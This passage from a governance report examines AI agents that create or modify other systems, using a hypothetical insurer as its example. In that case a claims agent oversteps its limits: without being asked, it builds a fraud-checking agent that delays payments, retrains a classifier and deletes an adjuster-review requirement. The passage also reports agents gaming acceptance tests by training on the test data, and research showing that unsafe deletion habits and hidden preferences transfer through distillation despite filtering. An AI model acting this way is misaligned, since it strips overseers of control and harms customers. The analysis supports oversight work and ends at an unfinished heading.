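Fine-tuning can also damage guard models, the classifiers that organisations use to check an agent's inputs or actions for harm. Developers often adapt these models to a particular field. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) found that training them on harmless examples from the new field could destroy their ability to separate harmful from harmless material. The damage was worse than in general-purpose models. The paper cites earlier work in which refusals by general-purpose models fell by about 55 percentage points after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. A method that protects the relevant internal features during training brought the refusal rate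 back to 75 per cent.

The finding doesn't show that the insurer's classifier is dangerous, because the classifier is not a guard model. The finding would matter more if the claims agent had retrained the filter that checks the agent's actions. The inventory would still list the filter under the same name, but its old test results would describe weights no longer in use.

#### When only the tools change

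A descendant with the same weights as its parent can still behave differently. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, along with destructive tools and non-destructive ones such as archiving or flagging for review. With the full set of tools, the unmodified model chose a destructive action first in 1.2 per cent of cases. When the researchers removed all but one of the non-destructive tools, it did so in 77.2 per cent.

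That rise occurred partly because a model with few harmless tools has few ways to avoid the harmful ones. But the model, the tasks and the measure were the same throughout. If a parent passed its tests with a full set of tools and then gave a sub-agent only a few, including one for deleting files, the parent's result would be a poor predictor of the sub-agent's behavior. Anyone choosing a test for the sub-agent would first need to know which tools it had.

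### How flaws pass from one model to another

A fine-tuned model can lose its parent's good properties. Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, as in the AutoMaster experiments, can pass on the teacher's bad properties. A careful developer would check the outputs for bad behaviour and remove any examples, but in 2025 researchers showed that the student might still pick up the bad properties. They called this effect subliminal learning.

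In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love an animal, such as the cat, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a student model, starting from the same base model, on the remaining lists. The researchers never give the student the instruction about cats, but when asked, it may name the cat as its favourite animal much more often than before fine-tuning.

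#### How reliable the effect is

Attempts to repeat the experiment have given mixed results. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) obtained meaningful transfer in only one of four models when it used instructions to give the teacher a preference, and the method failed for more complex ideas, such as the belief that AI is superior to humans. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, but can also occur between different models if the training questions cover a wide range of subjects.

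Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect came largely from a particular training method. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a common kind of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. With its add-on, called an adapter, the model's original weights W₀ become

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Here B and A are two narrow matrices, α scales their effect, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the change can take. A lower rank means fewer numbers to train. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

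The student's system prompt, the standing text given to a model before a conversation, also affected how often the trait appeared. One student that had learned from a teacher that liked wolves mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of answers when tested with the same system prompt as in training. With no system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9 per cent, close to the original model's 8.9 per cent. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an unstable way of passing on behaviour. An organisation that tests a model with the wrong system prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears in normal use.

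Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this account in November in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They adjusted the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for every rank. Transfer then fell steadily as the rank rose, with no peak in the middle. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully retrained student.

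However, full retraining was not a reliable defence, because with far more data it also passed on the preference. Penalties that keep a model close to its original weights made transfer stronger.

Adapters passed on hidden preferences most strongly in these studies, but anyone tracking created models can miss adapters if they search for full-sized models.

Feng and colleagues also found that many students answered "Qwen", the name of their base model, when asked for a favourite animal in one word. These students still brought the teacher's animal into stories and everyday answers. A tester who asked only that question would have missed most of the transfer.

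#### An unsafe habit in an agent

Dang and colleagues tested whether an agent's unsafe habits can pass to another model in the same way as a harmless liking for cats. They fine-tuned a teacher model on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the correct response, until it deleted readily. They then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files or producing reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained any of 25 word patterns related to deletion. They trained the student model on the remaining plans, which numbered between 64 and 245 depending on the run.

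The researchers tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks in which both destructive and harmless actions were reasonable. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5 per cent of 1,500 trials, compared with 1.2 per cent for the original model. Part of the increase came from the training format, which taught students to commit to an action immediately. A control student, whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible tools instead of destructive ones, chose a destructive action first in 6.9 per cent of trials.

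In a second environment, the agents could look around before acting and their actions took effect. There, 33.9 per cent of the student's episodes ended with something permanently destroyed, compared with 6.4 per cent for the original model and 11.2 per cent for the control.

Further checks on the data did not stop the transfer. A second language model read 1,200 filtered plans and removed only one, and students trained on the rest were no safer. Dang and colleagues could not identify what carried the habit. The filter itself may have played a part. The teacher proposed deletion for some tasks and not others, so the set of tasks that survived may have held information that no single plan contained. But the filter removed few of the larger models' plans, and those models still passed on the habit, so heavy filtering can't be the whole explanation.

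The size of the effect is uncertain, since three training runs with the same set-up gave 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 per cent. Dang and colleagues used LoRA throughout, tested only two model families and deliberately made the teacher unsafe. When they trained a teacher to delete only after a trigger phrase, its students did not learn to do this. The experiments show that unsafe behaviour can pass from teacher to student despite filtering, but not how often this happens in ordinary distillation.

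The affected students would have passed many ordinary checks. The main student scored 65.7 per cent on a general knowledge test, against 68.4 for the original model. Students also mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy something. The deletion habit appeared when the instructions left the choice open. A tester would have little reason to focus on deletion unless a record connected the student to its teacher. Dang and colleagues therefore recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks and treating a distilled model's origin as part of its safety evidence.

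### Whether the parent's assessment covers short-lived helpers

The insurer's risk committee could reasonably object to giving every sub-agent its own entry. The sub-agents that handle single files use an approved model, do part of an approved job and stop within hours. Separate entries would add 45,000 nearly identical lines every 90 days, and nobody would read them. The committee could argue that its assessment of the claims agent covered whatever help that agent needs, much as a company approves a program without approving each process it starts.

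Hsu and colleagues accept a version of this argument for agents that employees build on a shared company platform. They propose assessing the platform once and giving it a ceiling, a set of limits on how independently any agent may act, which kinds of action it can take and which data it can reach. Agents on the platform then inherit the assessment. The platform must enforce the ceiling in software, because a written policy could not guarantee it, and must keep an unalterable record of the limits that applied in each session. If any agent exceeds the ceiling, the assessment becomes void for all of them.

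The insurer has nothing like this. The committee could rely on its assessment of the claims agent if software limited each sub-agent to one file and prevented it from deploying code or contacting customers. But the committee never asked what the sub-agents would be able to do. Instructing the claims agent to start only harmless sub-agents would be weaker protection, since the claims agent has already rewritten one of its own instructions.

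A sub-agent's inherited limits also don't show how well it does its work. Hsu and colleagues state that a platform's assessment covers only containment. A sub-agent could stay within its one file and still misread every claim. The parent's accuracy score would not reveal this if the sub-agent used a different model, had different tools or saw less of the claim's history.

The argument is weakest for the fraud-checking agent and the classifier. Neither is short-lived, and the committee never considered whether software should hold customers' claims or decide how long they wait. Hsu and colleagues would keep an individual profile linked to the platform's assessment even for agents that inherit the platform's limits. They expect the platform to generate most of the basic profiles automatically from the configurations it already records, so the committee would not have to fill in 45,000 forms.

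## When the law treats a created or altered system as a new one

The insurer's committee can choose how many entries its inventory has, but the law determines which systems carry separate duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, those duties depend mainly on a system's purpose. The Union amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its strictest rules, which cover "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), these rules now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in listed fields, such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

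### What the Act covers

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The July amendments left this wording unchanged, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The definition includes no condition about who built the system, so the fraud-checking agent and the classifier count as AI systems. It's less clear whether each short-lived sub-agent is a system or only part of the claims agent, because the definition has no rule for counting systems.

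The Act doesn't define an agent. *EU AI Act FAQ*, an unofficial summary, quotes guidance that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are enough to cover agents. Agents therefore fall under the Act, but its rules assume that one company makes a product and another uses it.

Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not handling claims. The insurer's four changes therefore probably produced no high-risk system, even though the fraud-checking agent can delay any customer's payment.

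To see how the high-risk rules would work, suppose the insurer also sells health cover. The claims agent, again without being asked, trains a model on old claims and starts using it to set individual customers' premiums, a use that is on the high-risk list.

### Who the provider is when an agent did the building

Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, the person or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. An agent can't be a provider because it is neither a person nor a public body. The insurer is probably a provider, since its software built the pricing model from its data for use in its business.

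The insurer's lawyers could still dispute this. A company that "has" a system developed has normally asked for it, and nobody at the insurer asked for this one. The pricing model may also have no name or trademark. Accepting these arguments would reward companies for not watching their agents, so a court might well reject them, but the text of the Act doesn't rule them out.

A harder problem is that the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider sets out in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The pricing model has none of these documents, and its provider doesn't know it exists. A regulator could infer the purpose from what the model does, but the definition relies on what the provider has written. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, finds a similar gap when an existing agent moves into a high-risk field by itself.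 Schnurr argues that the relevant rule doesn't suit systems whose purpose comes from their own behaviour rather than from someone's decision to deploy them.

Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat a system as intended for high-risk uses if the vendor presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the vendor's examples or marketing promote such uses. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also covers agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

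On this reading, the vendor of a broadly marketed agent could be the provider of a high-risk system from the day of sale, before the agent had built anything. A vendor that sold its product strictly for drafting claims decisions would be less likely to be treated this way. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version won't bind the Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the Act.

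The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on sale or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. If the claims agent trained six versions of the pricing model and used one, the five rejected versions would probably remain exempt. The one it used would lose the exemption by the time it set a real customer's premium.

### When a change makes an existing system new

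Now suppose the insurer bought its pricing system from a vendor. Before the sale, the vendor completed a conformity assessment, the process of showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The claims agent later alters the pricing system.

The alteration is a "substantial modification" if the vendor didn't foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Removing the step in which an actuary checks unusual premiums would probably affect compliance, because it weakens human oversight. Using the system to decide which customers to investigate for fraud would change its purpose.

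A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same company keeps using it. This may take less work than it sounds, because Schnurr points to the Commission's general guide to product rules, under which a company needn't repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect. For most listed uses, including insurance, the provider also carries out the assessment itself.

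#### Whether the insurer made the change

The definition of a substantial modification covers any "change", so an agent's edit can qualify. Article 25, which sets out who must then act, is narrower. A user of the system (the Act's "deployer") or another third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if "they make" a substantial modification to it. They also become the provider if they put their own name on a high-risk system, or change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

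It is debatable whether the insurer "made" the claims agent's edit, because the agent used the insurer's account and permissions but no employee chose the change. If the edit doesn't count as the insurer's, the pricing vendor remains the provider of an altered system it has never seen. As Schnurr observes, the Act doesn't appear to require the modifier to tell the original provider, so the vendor might never find out. Treating the insurer as the maker is more workable, since the insurer can inspect and reverse the edit. The vendor would then have to share technical documentation and known failure modes with the insurer.

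The Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 in May 2026. Schnurr suggests that the guidelines list typical changes at each layer of a system, such as fine-tuning, new tools, revised instructions, altered filters and changes to human oversight. The claims agent's €2,000 rule would fall under both instructions and oversight. Schnurr leaves other cases open, including routine retraining on the last twelve months of data and new scoring weights that a user sets in the vendor's menu. Schnurr recommends that routine updates normally stay outside Article 25. The paper belongs to a series that Apple, Microsoft and other companies supported or advised. Those companies would benefit from this approach, though Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the views.

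#### Small changes and linked systems

An agent might raise the claims threshold by €50 a week for 40 weeks, so that no single step looked substantial. The Act has no express rule on whether to add such steps together. Its definition refers back to the initial conformity assessment, which suggests adding them, because the current system would be compared with the one the provider assessed and not with last week's version. But the definition also uses the singular "a change", which may count against adding them. Schnurr proposes checking periodically whether a series of small updates has together become substantial, and acknowledges that this would add to companies' compliance work.

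A system can also become riskier without anyone modifying it. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital links several systems from different vendors. The first scores patients' risk before surgery, and others use that score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its model under a plan it declared in advance, and the model becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the other systems may receive inputs outside the range in which their vendors tested them. The ward alarms may then work less well, even though none of the systems has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. The insurer would have the same problem if the claims agent improved the classifier and the fraud-checking agent used the classifier's labels.

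Systems already in use before a cut-off date come under the Act's high-risk rules only after a significant change in design, though public authorities have separate deadlines. An agent could make such a change and bring an old system under those rules without its owner knowing.

### Changes approved in advance

A change that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment isn't a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, the Act also requires the provider to have determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. For example, a vendor could plan monthly retraining on new claims and state how far accuracy may vary between groups of customers.

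The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices before sale, has a more detailed version of this idea, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its device and, once the FDA has authorised it, can make the planned changes without a new application for each. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for devices with AI functions in December 2024.

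The guidance asks for three things:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against set criteria and release the update.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and a change outside the plan may require a new application.

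#### How well this suits changes an agent chooses

The FDA's guidance also covers changes that software makes automatically, so a person doesn't have to choose each update under such a plan. Under a similar arrangement, an agent could retrain the insurer's classifier every month. It could even change the threshold for asking a human adjuster, if the insurer had tested every value from, say, €0 to €500 and software blocked anything higher.

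Such a plan is more practical than it may seem, because the agents that Lim and colleagues studied rarely changed their training strategy. A plan that fixed the strategy and left the details open would have covered most of what those agents did next. It would not cover the insurer's new fraud-checking agent, whose purpose nobody had assessed. A plan broad enough to allow whatever an agent might build would no longer describe specific changes.

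The plan also depends on reliable test results. An agent that both changed a system and ran its acceptance tests could meet the plan's criteria by training the system on the test data, as some agents did in Rank and colleagues' experiments. The insurer would need to prevent the agent from accessing the test data or releasing an update itself.

The EU exemption is easier to broaden than the FDA's. An FDA reviewer decides whether the range of changes in a plan is acceptable. Under the AI Act, the provider of an insurance pricing system assesses its own system, so it also decides how broadly to define its planned changes. Schnurr describes this breadth as a strategic choice because it affects who must reassess the system later.

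### Which systems enter the EU database

The provider of a high-risk system in one of the listed fields must register itself and the system in an EU database before selling the system or putting it into service. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control systems are in a section of the database closed to the public. Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system, and they may not use one that its provider has not registered.

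A system in a listed field can avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception doesn't cover systems that profile people. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning and still register the system. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept the duty to register, calling it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but reduced the information providers must supply.

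A provider can meet these duties only if it knows about the system beforehand. The insurer would break the rule as soon as its agent put the pricing model into service, and it would have no reason to check the database until someone found the model. Private companies don't have to register their use of other companies' systems, so their database entries wouldn't reveal the gap either.

The four original changes would still be missing from the database even if the insurer complied fully. None of them appears to fall within a listed use, so neither the registration duty for high-risk systems nor the one for exempted systems applies. A regulator who searched for the fraud-checking agent would find nothing.

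### The compute test for modified general-purpose models

The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many purposes and be used in many systems. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10²³ and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, calls this threshold a rule of thumb. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Orrick's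 *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

Suppose that training the original model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations and an agent fine-tunes it with 10²¹. The fine-tuning uses

10²¹ / (3 × 10²⁴) ≈ 0.03 per cent

of the original compute. A third of the original is 10²⁴ operations, so a thousand such steps would reach the line exactly and the next would cross it, provided that the steps add up.

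#### Whether successive steps add up

The Commission's FAQ refers to "the modification or fine-tuning", which leaves open whether a thousand steps count as one modification or a thousand. If each step counts separately, the agent never comes close to the threshold. The same is true if each step is compared with the latest version of the model, because the total compute used to produce that version keeps growing.

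There are good reasons to add the steps together. The test concerns how much the model has changed, and small changes can accumulate. If each step were counted separately, a company could avoid the threshold by dividing one large training run into many small ones. The Act already counts compute across stages when it uses the "cumulative" compute behind a model to identify those with systemic risk, though that provision doesn't govern modifications.

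Even then, the insurer would have to know how the steps relate. A thousand fine-tunes in sequence produce one heavily modified model, but a thousand separate fine-tunes of the same original produce a thousand slightly modified ones. The electricity bill could be the same in both cases, so the insurer would need a lineage record to tell them apart. That record would have to show which failed experiments contributed to the final model.

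The threshold can also be much lower than in the example. Developers don't always publish their training compute, and a modifier that can't learn or estimate the original model's compute uses a fixed threshold instead. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this threshold as a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. If the insurer didn't know its model's compute and the model had no systemic risk, it would cross the threshold at the 34th step instead of the 1,001st.

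#### What compute misses

Few ordinary companies that know the original figure are likely to cross the threshold by accident. The H100 processor in Rank and colleagues' experiments can reasonably be assumed to perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a ten-hour run uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Reaching 10²⁴ would take about 70,000 such runs and cost roughly $2 million at the rental prices they assumed.

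Dang and colleagues' deletion experiments showed that even small amounts of compute can change a model's behaviour. Such a change would use far less than a third of the original compute, so the insurer would have to notice it through the rules on high-risk systems or its own tests.

A company that modifies a model only for internal use may also be exempt. Schnurr explains that the Act's preamble indicates an exemption for purely internal processes if they aren't essential to a product or service for others, they don't affect people's rights, and the model has no systemic risk. A model that sets customers' premiums would probably fail the first two conditions.

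None of this applies to the company that trained the original model. Orrick reports that that company's later changes are part of the original model's lifecycle and never count as a new model, however much compute they use. This matters most for AI companies whose agents help build their next models. State laws in California, New York and Illinois also cover these companies.

### Who answers for a created system

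The AI Act assigns duties to document and assess, but a customer who overpaid because of the pricing model would want to know whom to sue. The defendant could be the vendor of the claims agent, the insurer, or the head of claims, who gave the agent its task. Blaming the agent itself is unlikely to work. In a 2024 case that *Law at the Speed of AI* cites, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

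#### The vendor

The vendor usually knows most about what its agent can do. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider any ability the product has to learn or acquire new features after sale. An injured person could argue that an agent that builds dangerous systems is defective. But the directive covers harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help a customer whose premium was too high.

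Courts may soon say more about developers' duties. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

#### The insurer

Kolt cites two proposals that would put more responsibility on the company using the agent. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2023) proposes treating some algorithms as employees for liability purposes. A company would answer for an algorithm that it substantially controlled and substantially benefited from. The insurer clearly benefits from the claims agent. It also controlled the permissions that let the agent build a pricing model, though it could argue that it had no control over a model it didn't know about.

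In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that because AI programs have no intentions for a court to examine, the law should hold the people and companies that use them to objective standards, such as reasonable care. The insurer's best defence would then be that it had set sensible limits on the agent and monitored it, but it had done neither.

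*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that the legal test is whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen, so it would not help the insurer to reply that nobody could have predicted this particular model. Published cases of agents exceeding their instructions make such harm easier to foresee.

The paper treats strict liability as an open question. Under strict liability, the insurer would pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The paper warns that companies may avoid using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure that risk. It proposes its own legal registry and control system as the remedy, so its authors have a stake in how serious the problem appears.

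#### The person who gave the task

The head of claims is easy to identify but is a poor candidate. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform, and asks whether the agent may use any platform or hand work to other agents. An instruction to cut fraud losses raises the same question, because it gives the head of claims' goal but not the means they approved. They may also lack the access needed to see or stop what the agent builds.

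The strongest default is to hold the insurer responsible, because it granted the permissions and can switch the systems off. The vendor may also be responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court in 2024 allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening tools had acted as an employer's agent. If courts follow that approach, an injured person could have a claim against both companies, which could then divide the liability between them by contract.

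### How Singapore approaches agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, in January 2026. In it, the authority asks organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's life and help users act responsibly.

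The Singapore framework would address the insurer's problem earlier than the AI Act does. A company that followed it would have considered which tools and data the claims agent needed, and might have noticed that cleaning up scanned documents doesn't require permission to deploy new software. What the agent needs matters for both the fraud-checking agent and the pricing model, but the AI Act's main duties apply only to the pricing model.

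The AI Act is stronger than Singapore's framework once a high-risk system exists, because it imposes binding duties and requires an entry in a database that authorities can search. Singapore's framework has no equivalent register and no legal test for when an altered agent becomes a new system. An insurer could ignore the framework without breaking any rule, although it could still be liable under other laws for harm its agents caused.

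## Deciding which created systems need their own record

If the insurer gave every created system its own entry and had someone check each one, the agents for single files would alone take about 42 hours of checking a day (500 agents at five minutes each), enough work for more than five full-time reviewers. But if the insurer gave created systems no entries, the fraud-checking agent would still have no owner and would go on holding claims.

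Too many entries can also make reviewers worse at their work. Reid and colleagues say that repeated approval requests wear people down until they approve by reflex. They recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk. When requests exceed it, the organisation should slow its agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They also suggest putting known errors into the queue to measure how many reviewers catch.

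Storing records costs little. Software can add 45,000 lines to a lineage record every quarter, and those lines would help an investigator after something went wrong. But people's time is limited, so a scope rule mainly determines which systems someone must assess, own and review later.

### Six possible tests

#### Lifetime

A system that keeps running after its task ends may go unmonitored, because its parent has already collected the result and started other work. Requiring an entry for every such system would cover the fraud-checking agent and the classifier, but it would miss an agent that rejects 300 claims in a two-minute run. An agent could also avoid the rule by stopping every hour and starting an identical replacement, so the rule should treat successive copies with the same job as one system.

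#### Permissions

The committee judged the claims agent's risk partly by what it could do, so its judgement doesn't cover a created system with permissions the claims agent lacks. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that sets up another agent to do something it lacks permission to do itself. People can also gain access through agents. A healthcare governance professional told Elsayed and Jones that when a colleague with access to patient data builds an agent and shares it, whoever uses the agent gets that access.

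Comparing lists of permissions would miss the fraud-checking agent, which uses the claims agent's permissions for a different job, so the test has to cover what each permission was for.

#### Changed weights

Fine-tuning can invalidate the parent model's test results, which is a good reason to assess the new model separately. But if fine-tuning determined which systems need an entry, the fraud-checking agent would not need one, because it runs on an unchanged model. That rule would also produce many useless entries, because agents often train several models for each one they submit. A model's entry can wait until the model goes into use, provided the lineage record shows where the other checkpoints are.

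#### Purpose

A system with a new purpose can do harm that nobody considered when approving its parent. However, a loosely worded purpose can cover almost anything. The claims agent's recorded purpose is drafting decisions on claims, which excludes both the fraud-checking agent and the classifier. If it were "handling claims efficiently", both would fit. The test also misses the rewritten instruction, because the claims agent still drafts decisions, though it consults adjusters less often.

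#### Effects outside the organisation

Customers can't read the insurer's inventory or switch off its agents. Reid and colleagues add that an organisation can't, on its own, reverse a commitment its agent has made to another organisation or take back data the agent has sent there. Hsu and colleagues similarly rate writing an internal case note as reversible and notifying a customer as hard to reverse.

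Under this test, an agent that only emails customers to confirm that a claim was received would need an entry, but one that changed every employee's access rights would not. The rule also has to include indirect effects, such as the classifier's effect on waiting times.

#### Power to create further systems

Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes, from reading data to creating sub-agents or giving credentials to another agent. They call the last class "amplifying" because it extends what the agent can do. If a system with no record creates another, an investigator may be unable to trace the new one back to anything the organisation approved. But an entry would add little for a research helper that starts two reader agents and stops with them a minute later. Requiring records only for systems that have created others would also leave out the fraud-checking agent, which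 needs one even though it has created nothing so far.

### Three levels of record

The six tests are more useful for deciding how much of a record a system needs than whether it needs one. Requiring an entry for every system that meets any one test would produce far too many entries, and requiring all six would exclude even the fraud-checking agent. The following approach combines ideas that no published source brings together in full. It applies Hsu and colleagues' idea of an inherited assessment to individual parent systems, and it borrows from *Law at the Speed of AI* the practice of linking each created agent to its creator's entry.

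A created system needs no entry of its own if it stays within the limits set in its parent's entry, stops when its task ends and affects outsiders only through the parent's work. An example is a sub-agent that the claims agent starts once to find a clause in a long policy. The parent's owner is responsible for the sub-agent, and only the lineage record lists it individually.

When an AI system repeatedly starts the same helper, one entry can cover all the copies as a class. The copies must share a model version, instructions, tools and type of access, and a change to any of these creates a new class. The entry names an owner, sets a maximum number of copies and shows how many have run. It also gives reviewers one place to record a shared fault. Hsu and colleagues point out that overly broad credentials on a company platform could affect every agent at once without appearing in any agent's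 separate profile.

A created system with a **full entry** gets its own assessment and owner. The practitioners Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted an "agent card" with similar contents: the owner, developer, risk assessment, inputs and outputs, connected tools and agents, degree of autonomy, and evidence that the agent has only the access it needs. The entry should also identify the created system's parent.

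A system in use would need a full entry if any of these is true:

- it has a purpose, permissions or outside effects that the parent's assessment didn't cover
- its weights have changed in a way that no approved plan allowed for
- it can create systems beyond those that the parent's entry allows

Outlasting its task would require at least a class entry, because a system that stays in place needs an owner and an end date.

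| Test | Agents for single files | Fraud-checking agent | Classifier | Rewritten instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it outlast the task? | No, unless orphaned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it go beyond approved permissions? | Not if software limits each to one file | Yes, it holds claims | Yes, it sets the order of work | Yes, it removes a required check |
| Have weights changed? | No | No | Yes | No |
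| Is the purpose new? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it affect outsiders? | Only through the claims agent | Yes, it delays payment | Yes, through waiting times | Yes, through decisions on claims |
| Can it create further systems? | Not if software prevents it | Possibly, with the permissions it received | No | No change |
| Record needed | One class entry | Full entry | Full entry | Fresh review of the claims agent's entry |

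The insurer would add three entries and reopen one. Only the purpose test identifies exactly the two systems that need full entries, but it is also the easiest to defeat with vague wording, which the other tests guard against.

### What the parent's entry must contain

Conventional risk assessment starts from a complete list of what a system will do. According to Reid and colleagues, many agents never get beyond the experimental stage because assessors won't approve behaviour that nobody can list in advance. Organisations usually restrict what the agent can do until a conventional assessment fits. They can restrict creation in the same way, by replacing the open-ended ability in a parent system's entry with a short list of what it may create.

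*Law at the Speed of AI* contains a detailed version. In its proposed scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, an organisation decides in advance:

- whether an agent may create others, and for what purpose
- how many it may create, and how many generations deep the chain may go
- which models, platforms and machines the created agents may use
- what they may access and spend, and when their credentials expire
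- whether each creation needs further approval

The organisation also sets ceilings for the group as a whole. These are necessary because individual limits multiply. If every agent may start ten others and the chain may be three generations deep, one parent can have

10 + 10² + 10³ = 1,110

descendants without any agent exceeding its own limit.

For the claims agent, the insurer might allow only agents that read one claim file each and are built from a single approved template. It could permit 150 at once and 600 a day, enough for the midday peak of about 125 if all the work falls within office hours. None could start another agent, deploy software or contact a customer. Each could spend up to €0.50, with a combined limit of €300 a day, and would stop after three hours even if the claims agent had crashed. Software would have to enforce these limits.

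Under such an entry, the claims agent would have had to ask for approval before building the fraud-checking agent, so the entry should name the person who decides. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that an agent must not approve requests from agents it created, since the decision would then be made by the same group that the approval is meant to check.

#### What reopens the assessment

*Law at the Speed of AI* describes a July 2026 circular that requires government agencies in New South Wales to reassess a use of AI whenever its risk, context or functionality changes. This wording is broad enough to cover the claims agent's new €2,000 rule, but someone still has to notice the change.

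Hsu and colleagues give a more specific list, much of which software could check. An assessment would normally lapse if the system moved into a new field of use, began taking a more consequential type of action, lost a critical control, changed owner, gained new routes for delegating work, or had a change of model or harness that could alter tested behaviour. The requirement to consult an adjuster was a control, so deleting it for smaller claims would reopen the entry even though the agent's model, tools and purpose stayed the same.

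Not every change should have this effect. Hsu and colleagues sort changes into three groups: those that void an assessment, those that require only partial retesting, and those that don't matter. For example, the insurer could accept a spelling correction in the template without review but retest the agents' reading accuracy after a change to how they receive scanned pages.

### Small changes that add up

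A review threshold can miss a series of small changes. Suppose the insurer requires a fresh review when the limit for consulting an adjuster changes by more than €100, and an agent raises that limit by €50 a week. Software that compares each value with the previous week's will never trigger a review, whereas software that compares it with the value the committee assessed will trigger one in the third week, when the difference reaches €150. EU law leaves open whether small modifications add up, but an organisation can settle the matter for its own inventory by always comparing with the last assessed version. The tenth version of the template for helpers, likewise, should be close to the version that someone assessed, not just to the ninth.

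Written instructions are harder to compare, because changing "must" to "may" is a tiny edit with a large effect. The insurer could compare behaviour instead. It might keep 200 old claims that the agent can't access in advance, run them through the current version every month, and order a review if more than 5 per cent of the decisions differ from those of the assessed version. Agents can respond differently to the same task, so Hsu and colleagues recommend repeated runs. The insurer would need these to measure how much the decisions vary when the agent hasn't changed.

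If the agent removed a rule on the 3rd and restored it on the 28th, a monthly comparison would still miss both changes, and only a log of each change would show them.

Entries can also expire. In a footnote, Hsu and colleagues suggest that an assessment should lapse after a set number of days unless someone confirms or retests it. With a 90-day limit, the weekly €50 increases could total at most €650 before the entry lapsed. Expiry doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change. But a busy owner may renew an entry without checking it, so renewing a full entry for a high-risk system should require new test results.

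### Registering agents with an outside body

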